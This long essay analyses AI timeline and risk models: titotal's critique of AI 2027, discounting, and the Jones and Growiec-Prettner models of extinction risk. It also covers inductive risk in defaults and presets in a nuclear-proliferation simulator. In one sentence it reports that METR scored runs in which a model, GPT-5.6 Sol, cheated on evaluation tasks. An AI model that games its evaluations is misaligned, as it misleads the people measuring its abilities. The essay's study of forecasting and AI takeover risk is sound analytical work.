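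In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, Lifland answers that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the initial doubling time, because he thinks the doubling time depends on the system's level of ability. A system with a lower horizon should start with a slower doubling, so that its doubling time is 4.5 months when it reaches a horizon of 15 minutes. On this view, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need 16 years for its first doubling.

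This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it also shows that the model needs a link between the starting horizon and the length of the first doubling. The link matters for ordinary measurement errors too. If the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes, changing only that number delays the faster curve's tenth original doubling by 1.6 months, while lengthening the first doubling as Lifland recommends delays it by 5 months.

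The original simulation never faced this problem because it used exactly 15 minutes in every run, despite the error bars on METR's measurement. It also fixed the 10% reduction, without explaining why it should be 10%. That number matters a great deal:

| Each doubling shorter by | 10 doublings | 16 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 months | 50 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
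| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 22 months | 22.5 months |

Lifland gave the reduction a range in an update in May 2025.

### Reasons for a faster curve

The main evidence for acceleration in the April 2025 forecast was that METR's doubling time had been 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019. titotal replied that this could be a blip or a new steady pace, and the AI Futures Project now agrees that it is weak evidence. Another argument was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this suggests slower growth, because the older models existed well before their release dates, so the real gaps between models were longer than the graph shows. Lifland withdrew the argument.

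METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people. An AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall below 80%, however long the task. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at a finite amount of compute, which cannot happen under exponential growth.

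titotal doubts that horizons should ever be infinite. The AI Futures Project concedes that an AI could be better than people and still drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, though it thinks this less likely. The bigger weakness is that the argument doesn't say when the curve bends. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach a century and only then shoot up, in which case both forecasters' thresholds would come before the bend.

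The other argument is that long projects use the same skills over and over, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. So an AI that can manage a year of work may need little extra to manage two, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of specialised knowledge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. On these tasks, an AI that recovers from its mistakes can keep going, and Redwood thinks progress is already faster than exponential. The argument is much weaker for work in which the AI can't tell that it has gone wrong.

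titotal's intuition is the opposite. An amateur with tutorials can do a week-long coding job, but a year-long one takes years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

Lifland later tested the formula against his own intuitions. Without working out what his answers would imply, he estimated how hard it is to go from 1 hour to 4 hours, from 1 week to 4 weeks, and from 1 year to 4 years. The first comparison implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, and the second implied 30%. No fixed percentage fits both, so by his own account the formula is too steep for short tasks relative to long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that was both as simple and a better fit, so he kept this one with a median of 8%.

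These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they give almost no support for a particular percentage. The far end of the curve also looks strange, because at the original settings the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, even if AI doesn't help with the research. It is hard to see what developers could change in five weeks to achieve that.

### A second acceleration, and a curve nobody used

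The model also assumes in every run that AI speeds up AI research, so even the runs labelled exponential grow faster than exponentially.

Lifland's median multiplier for the speed of algorithmic research was about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once superhuman coders exist. The program interpolated geometrically between the two, so the multiplier at the halfway point was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. Compute supplied the other half of progress and got no such boost, so overall progress at that point was about twice its original speed.

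titotal ran the same formula backwards and found that it made AI progress at the start of the simulation about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The formula could match both the present multiplier and no speedup in 2022 only if superhuman coders raised the multiplier to a mere 1.17.

A geometric path for the multiplier falls below 1 when extended into the past, although the multiplier should equal 1 when researchers have no AI. One way to avoid this is to apply the geometric path to the excess over 1, which here grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier then approaches 1 in the past, and halfway to superhuman coders it is 1.9 instead of 3.1. Both versions start and finish at the same values, so a user who checked only those two parameters would miss the difference.

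The AI Futures Project called the problem a bug and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder about 9 months later. The median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones the project made on its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

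The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that it would level off around 2.0, and reported that moving this ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling in that test was above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, as titotal noted, the curve never reaches the target. (titotal's own fit, which let the data choose the ceiling, put it close to existing scores. That can't be right either, since reference solutions score 1.0.)

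The simulation didn't use the curve, so the ceiling had no direct effect on the results. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed these ranges. The write-up lists the ranges, but a reader could easily have spent time disputing the ceiling instead.

### Are flawed models still useful for decisions?

titotal thinks that a model needs strong conceptual reasons or a successful check against data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and that AI 2027's has neither. Its wide ranges still severely understate the uncertainty. titotal recommends plans that would work in very different futures and declines to offer rival dates, since precise forecasts would only make people overconfident.

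Lifland replies that people can't avoid the question. Someone who starts law school gives up a lot now for benefits spread over decades, and enrolling without considering AI amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. He also finds "extreme uncertainty" too vague to plan with. An equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years implies only a 1% chance in the coming decade. Giving even a little weight to the views of AI companies' staff makes that chance much higher, which would justify different plans. He thinks combining a flawed model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

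Decisions do imply probabilities, even unspoken ones. But a model improves on a guess about when AGI will arrive only if people know more about its inputs than about the date. This is true of METR's doubling time but not of the 10% reduction, because hardly anyone has a view about the reduction that is independent of when they expect AGI. That part of the model therefore mostly restates an intuition about the date in a form that is harder to recognise.

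Publishing the model had one clear benefit, since other people could then find its bugs. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, observes that posting a wrong answer at length is how to attract thoughtful criticism and then make the model less wrong. But the benefit goes mainly to people who follow the corrections, and many more people saw the original story.

### Three to five years from a new model

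The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the old one. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the faster curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year shift from the first of those dates roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before full automation of coding | 2 years |
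| Limited compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

The first two rows, which account for three of the five years, are mostly changes to the equations. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so part of the gain fades. The old model had no parameter for this effect, so a user could not have discovered it by moving a slider. The project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

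The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, and in April 2025 his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's two methods gave 2027 and 2028. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The median is later than the most likely year in a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

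Evidence from 2026 then made the dates earlier again, mostly in the April revision and slightly more in the August one. Kokotajlo's dates are now fairly close to those the old model gave, but this is only weak evidence that the old equations were right. The new dates rely on measurements that didn't exist in April 2025, and a model can get a date roughly right because its errors cancel out.

### The same complaint about climate models

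Economists had a similar argument over integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy to estimate the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck of MIT wrote in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017) that modelers have so much freedom that they can get almost any result, and that the models look scientific enough to mislead policymakers. He particularly criticized the damage function, which converts warming into lost economic output.

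Martin Weitzman, another economist, had shown in 2012 how much its shape matters by adding one term to a standard damage function:

| Warming | Output lost, standard function | Output lost, with Weitzman's term |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |

The two functions are practically the same for moderate warming, where economists have at least some data, but very different for catastrophic warming. Pindyck also rejected the usual remedy of drawing the parameters at random, arguing that Monte Carlo simulation adds nothing if nobody knows the true relationship. His objection applies to AI 2027's model, whose thousands of runs all used the same 10%.

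Defenders of climate models answered much as Lifland did. They argued that governments have to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and that a government that refuses to estimate climate damage may in effect treat it as zero. John Weyant, who directed Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, also argued that the models are more useful for understanding how policies and assumptions interact than for producing a single number. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance and cost of a catastrophe. His critics replied that experts also rely on models, but mental ones that nobody can inspect.

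Pindyck's criticism is probably more serious for AI timelines than for climate. Climate models contain some well-tested physics, while titotal had 11 data points on time horizons. But AI forecasters can find out sooner that they were wrong, because AI 2027's curves give different predictions for 2027, while nobody will observe the economy at 6°C of warming this decade.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to try other equations. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the same METR data, sometimes by giving a reason to ignore certain points, and endorsed none of them:

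| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

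The top two curves already look wrong, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours. The other four are still possible, at least on these dates, and no single equation would cover them all, whatever range its parameters were given. The AI Futures Project liked this exercise and said it would have fitted well on its own blog.

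A simulation can include several equations, as AI 2027's did, but the modeller has to give each one a weight, and the median can hide disagreement between them. In a simple version with equal weights on the exponential and faster curves, half the runs reach Lifland's threshold after about 37 months and half after about 72, with none in between. Publishing a result for each equation is more informative than publishing one median.

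Testing an equation on past data can catch errors, as when titotal's backward run exposed the bug in the research multiplier, but it is much less useful for choosing between equations that pass. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon while the other was still at a few months. The AI Futures Project's own test was also unstable. The exponential version matched past horizons better before the project fixed the bug, and the faster version matched them better afterwards. The project admits that this good match was luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

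New data will separate the curves eventually. Ignoring research speedups, the original settings predict these 80% horizons:

| Date | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 5 years |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. That is below both curves, but the curves then differed by much less than the measurement uncertainty. In March 2027 they should differ by a factor of nearly four, which METR could detect if its tasks can measure horizons that long. On the faster curve, Jurkovic's threshold would then be only five months away, so the test would give little warning.

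Running several models helps if they are really different and use common inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic published results from two methods, but the second contains a version of the first, so most errors in the horizon curve affect both. Their results also show why common inputs matter. Switching methods moved Lifland's median by only a year, from 2027 to 2028, but professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032 when they used the second method with their own parameters. Someone who compared Lifland's 2027 with FutureSearch's 2032 might blame the equations for a gap that came mostly from the parameters. Climate modellers address this through exercises like those of the Energy Modeling Forum, where teams run different models on the same scenarios. Makers of AI timelines could similarly give every model the same compute growth and milestone.

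For an ordinary user, the easiest remedy is a switch that turns a mechanism off. When titotal removed research speedups from Lifland's second method, the median moved four years later, but the most likely date hardly changed. On the AI Futures Model's website, a user who rejects faster-than-exponential horizon growth can select exponential growth. When people disagree about whether a mechanism exists, a switch represents their disagreement better than a slider. But users can only switch off mechanisms that the model includes, and the old model had no switch for a shortage of experiment compute because its makers hadn't modelled it. That shortage later accounted for about a year of the delay.

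## Which parameters carry value judgements

Value parameters express judgements about what matters and how much. For example, a model that adds up costs and benefits over a century needs a number for how much the welfare of someone born in 2126 should count compared with the welfare of someone alive now. More data cannot settle that number, as it can a dispute about growth curves. Values also affect factual parameters, since a modeller with thin evidence has to decide which mistake she would rather risk, and they affect which outcomes a model includes.

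### Discounting the future

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates with a discount rate. At 3% a year, £103 next year is worth £100 today. The usual formula for the rate is

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The curvature of utility, θ, sets how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra £100 does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if θ is 2, it does a quarter as much.

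The growth rate is a forecast, but choosing ρ and θ requires value judgements. Researchers can measure how people save and insure themselves, but those measurements don't show that a government should treat future generations the way a household treats its own future.

In these models θ also determines aversion to risk. Suppose a gamble has even odds, and losing it halves consumption. With θ at 1, the gamble is worth taking if winning more than doubles consumption. With θ at 1.5, winning has to nearly triple consumption, and with θ at 2, no gain is large enough to justify the gamble.

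The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate policy. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. It set time preference at 0.1% a year and used logarithmic utility, which means a θ of 1 (Mankiw 2006, *Nordhaus on the Stern Review*). According to *Debating Climate Economics*, these settings and growth of about 1.3% give a discount rate of 1.4%, much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) replied that the case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on the values chosen for time preference and θ. He preferred modest cuts at first and deeper ones later.

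The next table varies Stern's two settings and keeps growth at 1.3%. The last row is close to what Nordhaus favoured:

| Time preference | Curvature | Discount rate | Value today of £1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | £70,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | £63,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | £18,000 |

Spending £100,000 now to prevent that damage is worthwhile in the first row and wasteful in the other three, although all four use the same climate science.

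Stern's main argument was that a person's welfare should not count for less because of when she is born. He kept the 0.1% only to allow for the chance of human extinction, so even this value parameter includes an estimate of a hazard. Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with how people actually save and invest. In a thought experiment quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, he imagined a wrinkle in the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it, which he thought absurd.

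A simpler calculation from the two settings gives about 8%. With logarithmic utility, growth cancels out, so an endless yearly loss of 0.01% is worth 0.01/0.1, or 10%, of one year's consumption when it begins. Discounting this for 194 years at 0.1% leaves 8%. Raising the time preference to 1.5% reduces the answer to 0.04%. The example does show how much people today can be required to give up when the rate is near zero. But a defender of such a rate can reply that the payment protects every later generation, and that much of the apparent absurdity comes from pretending to know the economy of 2200 so exactly.

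People often confuse ρ, the rate of pure time preference, with r, the discount rate on money. In his summary, Mankiw calls the 0.1% a "near-zero discount rate", and Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complains that a newspaper article wrongly implied a near-zero discount rate on money. The same confusion could easily arise with AI models. GATE's default of 5% is a rate on consumption, so copying it into a box for pure time preference would be a mistake. The gap between the two rates becomes very large if AI makes growth explosive. With ρ at 3%, θ at 1.5 and growth of 30% a year, the discount rate on money is 48%, of which 45 percentage points come from θ multiplied by growth.

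### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. In his simplest model, it should continue as long as

v(c) < g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American figures put a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

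If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and people should stop when v reaches 10. With θ at 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With θ at 2, consumption only has to grow 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and people should never start with either value of θ. Jones says that both values of δ are "completely made up". Doubling δ, a factual parameter, can change the advice as much as any change in value judgements.

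In his second model, the risk comes once, at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little to what ordinary growth would eventually provide. That limit doesn't apply to longer lives, so in the lower rows halving mortality matters much more than infinite wealth.

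Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over the world's main decisions. (People use p(doom) for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) If the AI shares human aims, growth rises from 1.75% to a much higher rate for good, and if it does not, everyone dies immediately. With growth of 30%, a planner acting for humanity would accept at most these probabilities of extinction:

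| Time preference | Curvature 1 | Curvature 1.5 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

The paper's table and summary both give the central figure as 0.28%, though one sentence gives it as 0.0028%. With θ at 0.7 and time preference at 1% or more, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Faster growth also raises the highest risk the planner would accept. With time preference at 3%, increasing growth from 5% to 40% raises this limit from 9% to 53% when θ is 1, but only from 0.11% to 0.30% when θ is 1.5.

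A lower discount rate does not always make the planner more cautious. Growiec and Prettner's statement that a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk holds only in the first column, where the benefits of growth never run out and a patient planner gives the distant ones more weight. In the other two columns, patience lowers the risk the planner will accept, because utility soon nears its ceiling either way, whereas extinction eliminates the whole future. Patience also makes delayed extinction less acceptable. If extinction were certain, the planner with θ at 1.5 would accept it only if it were at least 196 years away with a time preference of 3%, and 3,567 years away with 0.2%. With θ at 1, the figures are 42 and 267 years.

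The planner with logarithmic utility and 3% time preference would accept a 45% risk, which looks reckless, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. These choices are compatible because consumption rises eightfold in seven years at 30% growth, so the sacrifice means reaching each level of consumption seven years later.

### The value of being alive

The huge gap between 45% and 0.28% depends partly on a setting that readers could easily miss. Both models give death a utility of zero, so they also need to specify how much better than death an ordinary life is. Jones does this by fixing v at 6. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

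u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

which reaches zero at C = 1, the level they interpret as bare subsistence. Their results imply that C is about 47,000 today, so the average person would be consuming 47,000 times the subsistence level. That looks like a figure in dollars a year, with subsistence at one dollar.

With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If the unit is dollars, that is roughly $20 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. Setting the value to 6 and keeping time preference at 3% and growth at 30% gives very different limits:

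| Curvature | Limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and that a planner with realistic risk aversion would reject transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. In the last column, raising θ from 1 to 2 lowers the limit about 7-fold instead of about 40,000-fold. An 8% or 16% limit is still below the risk that many forecasters expect, so the planner might still refuse, but the decision would then depend heavily on the forecast.

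The figure of 6 is also disputable. It comes from what people pay to avoid small risks to their own lives, and someone may reasonably think that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Jones notes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would be more cautious about extinction.

### Choosing a default when mistakes have a cost

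Nobody would mistake the discount rate for a measurement. Alignment difficulty is different, since in principle it is a fact about AI systems, though an unknown one. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives an argument for why values enter even there, which philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk:

1. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
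2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, so the work involves value judgements.

In Rudner's example, anyone would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. His argument does not rely on scientists being biased or choosing topics they care about, since he accepts that people could regard those influences as outside scientific method.

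The philosopher Heather Douglas made the argument central to the modern debate. In a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, she says that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". She also applies the argument to steps before the final conclusion, such as classifying ambiguous data. METR made this kind of choice when it scored the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

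Now take a modeller whose program offers two worlds, one where alignment is easy and one where it is hard, and has to load one of them first. Her evidence gives the hard world a probability of 30%. If wrongly showing users the easy world is k times as harmful as wrongly showing them the hard one, she minimises expected harm by loading the hard world whenever its probability is above

1/(1 + k)

If complacency and needless alarm are equally bad, the threshold for loading the hard world is a 50% probability, and the modeller should load the easy world. If complacency is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17% and she should load the hard world. These figures are invented. Rudner's premises fit this case well because the same evidence supports different defaults depending on how bad each mistake is.

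Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and that an error would have different consequences in each. A regulator and an investor who use the same simulation would want different values of k, so the modeller cannot choose one that is right for both. She can follow Jeffrey's advice by dropping the default world and drawing the hard world in 30% of Monte Carlo runs. His objection largely succeeds where a program allows this.

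Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability *is* 30%, which again requires a standard for when the evidence is strong enough. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone can have a degree of confidence without first accepting a second claim about what it is. But publishing a figure still involves decisions. If the modeller's evidence is compatible with anything from 15% to 45%, she has to decide whether to publish the range or one number, and how much longer to investigate. The harm an error could cause is a good reason to investigate longer, particularly when the range includes a threshold that users care about.

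The harm of complacency is a bad reason for a modeller to report a 40% chance of the hard world when she believes it is 30%. A user who thinks complacency is twice as bad as alarm will plan for the hard world if its probability is above 33%, so her adjustment would switch him from planning for the easy world to planning for the hard one. He has already allowed for the harm of complacency in setting that threshold, and she would be counting it again without his knowledge.

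Gregor Betz, another philosopher, defends value-free science differently. He argues that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, making error so unlikely that its consequences no longer matter. The modeller could say that present evidence rules out neither world, and that in the hard world her model gives a certain risk under a certain policy. Such conditional statements are an excellent way to report results, but a ministry that must decide this year learns little from hearing that both worlds are possible. How much precision to give up to avoid error depends on what users need, so the model's purpose still matters. Betz's method also leaves the modeller to choose which parameter values the program loads, unless she makes every user choose.

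Part of Rudner's argument still applies because the program needs a starting value. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* accepts that critics rightly faulted his reasoning, but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A menu with two worlds is very restrictive, since 30% has to become either "easy" or "hard". Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that Rudner's defenders have failed to answer Jeffrey, or Isaac Levi's objection that only decisions about how to act, not those about what to believe, presuppose value judgements. Even if Henschen is right, setting a default is an action, and it affects the modeller's users. The argument from inductive risk is therefore persuasive for defaults, coarse difficulty levels and the decision to stop collecting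 evidence, but it only weakly supports the idea that her 30% must itself contain a value judgement.

### What gets counted

A definition of catastrophe can contain a value judgement even when the result looks like a plain probability. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative settings, there is an 80% chance that AI takes over the main decisions, but only a 15% chance of doom. The remaining 65% is the chance that AI takes over and governs permanently in humanity's interest, which they call cornucopia. Someone who thinks people must govern themselves could accept all these probabilities and still report an 80% chance of catastrophe.

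The last of Carlsmith's six premises, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is also largely a judgement about how bad that loss would be. Carlsmith gives it a 95% probability. A reader who gave it 50%, perhaps because people might live comfortably under AI rule, would lower Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to under 3% without disagreeing about anything AI will do.

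The choice of whose welfare to count can make an even bigger difference. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives future generations a weight of zero by default to show that people alive today have selfish reasons to spend heavily. With a 1% extinction risk over ten years, half of it avoidable, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. In his Monte Carlo simulations, the same change raises average spending from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP and lowers the share of runs in which no spending is worthwhile from 33% to 15%. A weight of zero is sensible in an argument meant to persuade selfish people, but a user who took 15.8% as the recommended budget would also be accepting that future generations don't count.

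The choice of discount rate can also contain an unstated judgement about population ethics. A planner who cares about average welfare uses ρ, while one who cares about total welfare gives more weight to larger populations and so uses ρ minus the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, a 3% rate becomes 2%. In Growiec and Prettner's model with logarithmic utility, this raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to about 55%. The planner accepts more risk here because more people would benefit from the growth.

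Other outcomes have no variable. Growiec and Prettner leave out inequality, accidents and deliberate misuse. The first of Jones's papers leaves out safety research, so it cannot represent the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Neither economic model counts the welfare of animals or any welfare AI systems may have. Some of these omissions only keep the mathematics manageable, and a modeller who leaves out inequality may care about it a great deal. But the optimisation gives an omitted harm no weight, so a policy that causes it will look better than it should.

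Halving mortality has a large effect in Jones's model, so a cautious modeller who includes every harm but no medical benefits is also making a consequential choice about what to count.

Omitting a variable from a model can affect its results as much as the choice of discount rate. In climate economics, *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) added non-market damages and changing relative prices to an established climate model. As people get richer, manufactured goods become plentiful but clean rivers and wild species do not, so damage to nature becomes more costly relative to other losses. Suppose the relative value of such damage rises by 2% a year (an invented figure). At the 4.1% discount rate in the earlier table, £1 million of damage in a century, measured at today's prices, is then worth £130,000 today instead of £18,000. A user who objects to the lower figure may blame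 the discount rate, even though the figure is low in large part because the model omits changing relative prices.

### Influenced by values, but not arbitrary

People can argue about the value judgements in a model by working out what they imply. This is a reply to those who worry that any choice is acceptable once values enter a model. It is open even to someone who thinks value judgements are neither true nor false, a view that Franco, in *Metaethics and Values in Science*, connects to part of the ideal of value-free science. Jones, for example, finds that with θ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. He calls that result unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer a higher θ. Nordhaus's wrinkle is an argument of the same type.

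Douglas argues that values may legitimately help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not take the place of evidence. The modeller with two worlds can check herself for this bias by imagining different evidence. If complacency is five times as bad as alarm, she should load the hard world when its probability is 30% and switch to the easy one if new evidence lowers that probability to 10%. If she would keep the hard world whatever the evidence, she has picked the conclusion she wants users to reach.

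## Should presets be neutral or openly value-laden?

A preset makes many choices for the user at once. Its maker can try to keep her own views out of it, or she can include them openly and label them. Whether she can keep them out depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least five senses. It helps to compare these on a real simulator.

### One simulator, three presets

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether AI will help states build nuclear weapons in secret. Their model scores the capability to hide a weapons programme and the capability to detect one on the same abstract scale. Hiding starts at 20 and can't go above 120. Detection starts at 50 and gains 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven. Once hiding overtakes detection, the chance of catching a secret programme soon falls from near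 certainty to a floor of 10%. States attempt a secret programme at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years on average.

The three presets differ only in how fast hiding improves:

| Preset | Doubling time | Basis | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images | 0.17 | 16% |
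| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Moore's law for computer chips; the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Pace at which some AI capabilities have doubled | 0.40 | 33% |

Hiding overtakes detection after about 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years respectively. From then on, nearly every attempt has a 90% chance of staying hidden, so each remaining year adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to the expected number. With Transformative AI, the 8.9 remaining years add 0.40. Even infinitely fast progress could raise that only to 0.45.

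The presets lead to different policies. Allison and Herzog test a "moonshot", a programme of three large improvements in detection within six years. It removes 98% of the expected undetected attempts under Limited AI, 49% under Disruptive AI and 2.5% under Transformative AI. They therefore favour investing in detection if AI improves moderately, and controls on AI itself if it improves very fast. They present the model as an aid to thinking and don't forecast which preset will come true. People who doubt the inputs can change them in the browser version.

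### Five meanings of "neutral"

Suppose a maker wants a neutral preset, and half the experts she consults expect the 36-month doubling time while the other half expect 7 months.

Looking for a preset that contains no value judgements can't help her choose between the two doubling times, because both are claims about technology. A preset without value judgements can also still be slanted or wrong.

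She could take the middle of expert opinion. With an even split, every number from 7 to 36 is a median, so she has to average, and the answer depends on what she averages. The middle two rows below come from putting two different averages into the simulator's equations:

| Setting | Doubling time | Expected undetected attempts | With the moonshot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camp | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 98% |
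| Average of the doubling times | 21.5 months | 0.28 | 0.20 | 27% |
| Average of the growth rates | 11.7 months | 0.37 | 0.34 | 7% |
| Second camp | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 2.5% |

One camp thinks the moonshot would work almost perfectly, and the other thinks it would be almost useless. Neither camp expects a 27% reduction, and a maker who averaged growth rates would have ended up very close to the second camp's position.

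A preset could also be neutral by balancing the camps. The maker could give each camp half of the Monte Carlo runs, as with two experts who disagree, and report the two sets of results separately. (If she pooled them, she would get a reduction of about 30%, which is the same problem again.) But she has to decide who counts as a camp. *We made a map of the doom debate* cites Yann LeCun as putting the chance of human extinction from AI at under 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as putting it at over 99.99%. The range in the title of a forum post, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, excludes LeCun, and a reader suggested that people were voting the post down for this reason. Equal shares would also mislead users if 19 of 20 experts were in one camp.

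Both camps can cite a measured trend, one for 3D printing and the other for frontier AI, so staying close to measured trends does not make a preset neutral. The camps disagree about which of these more closely resembles the work of hiding a weapons programme, and neither trend measures that. The 25 months between GPT-4 and o3 are a doubling time only if o3 was twice as capable for this purpose.

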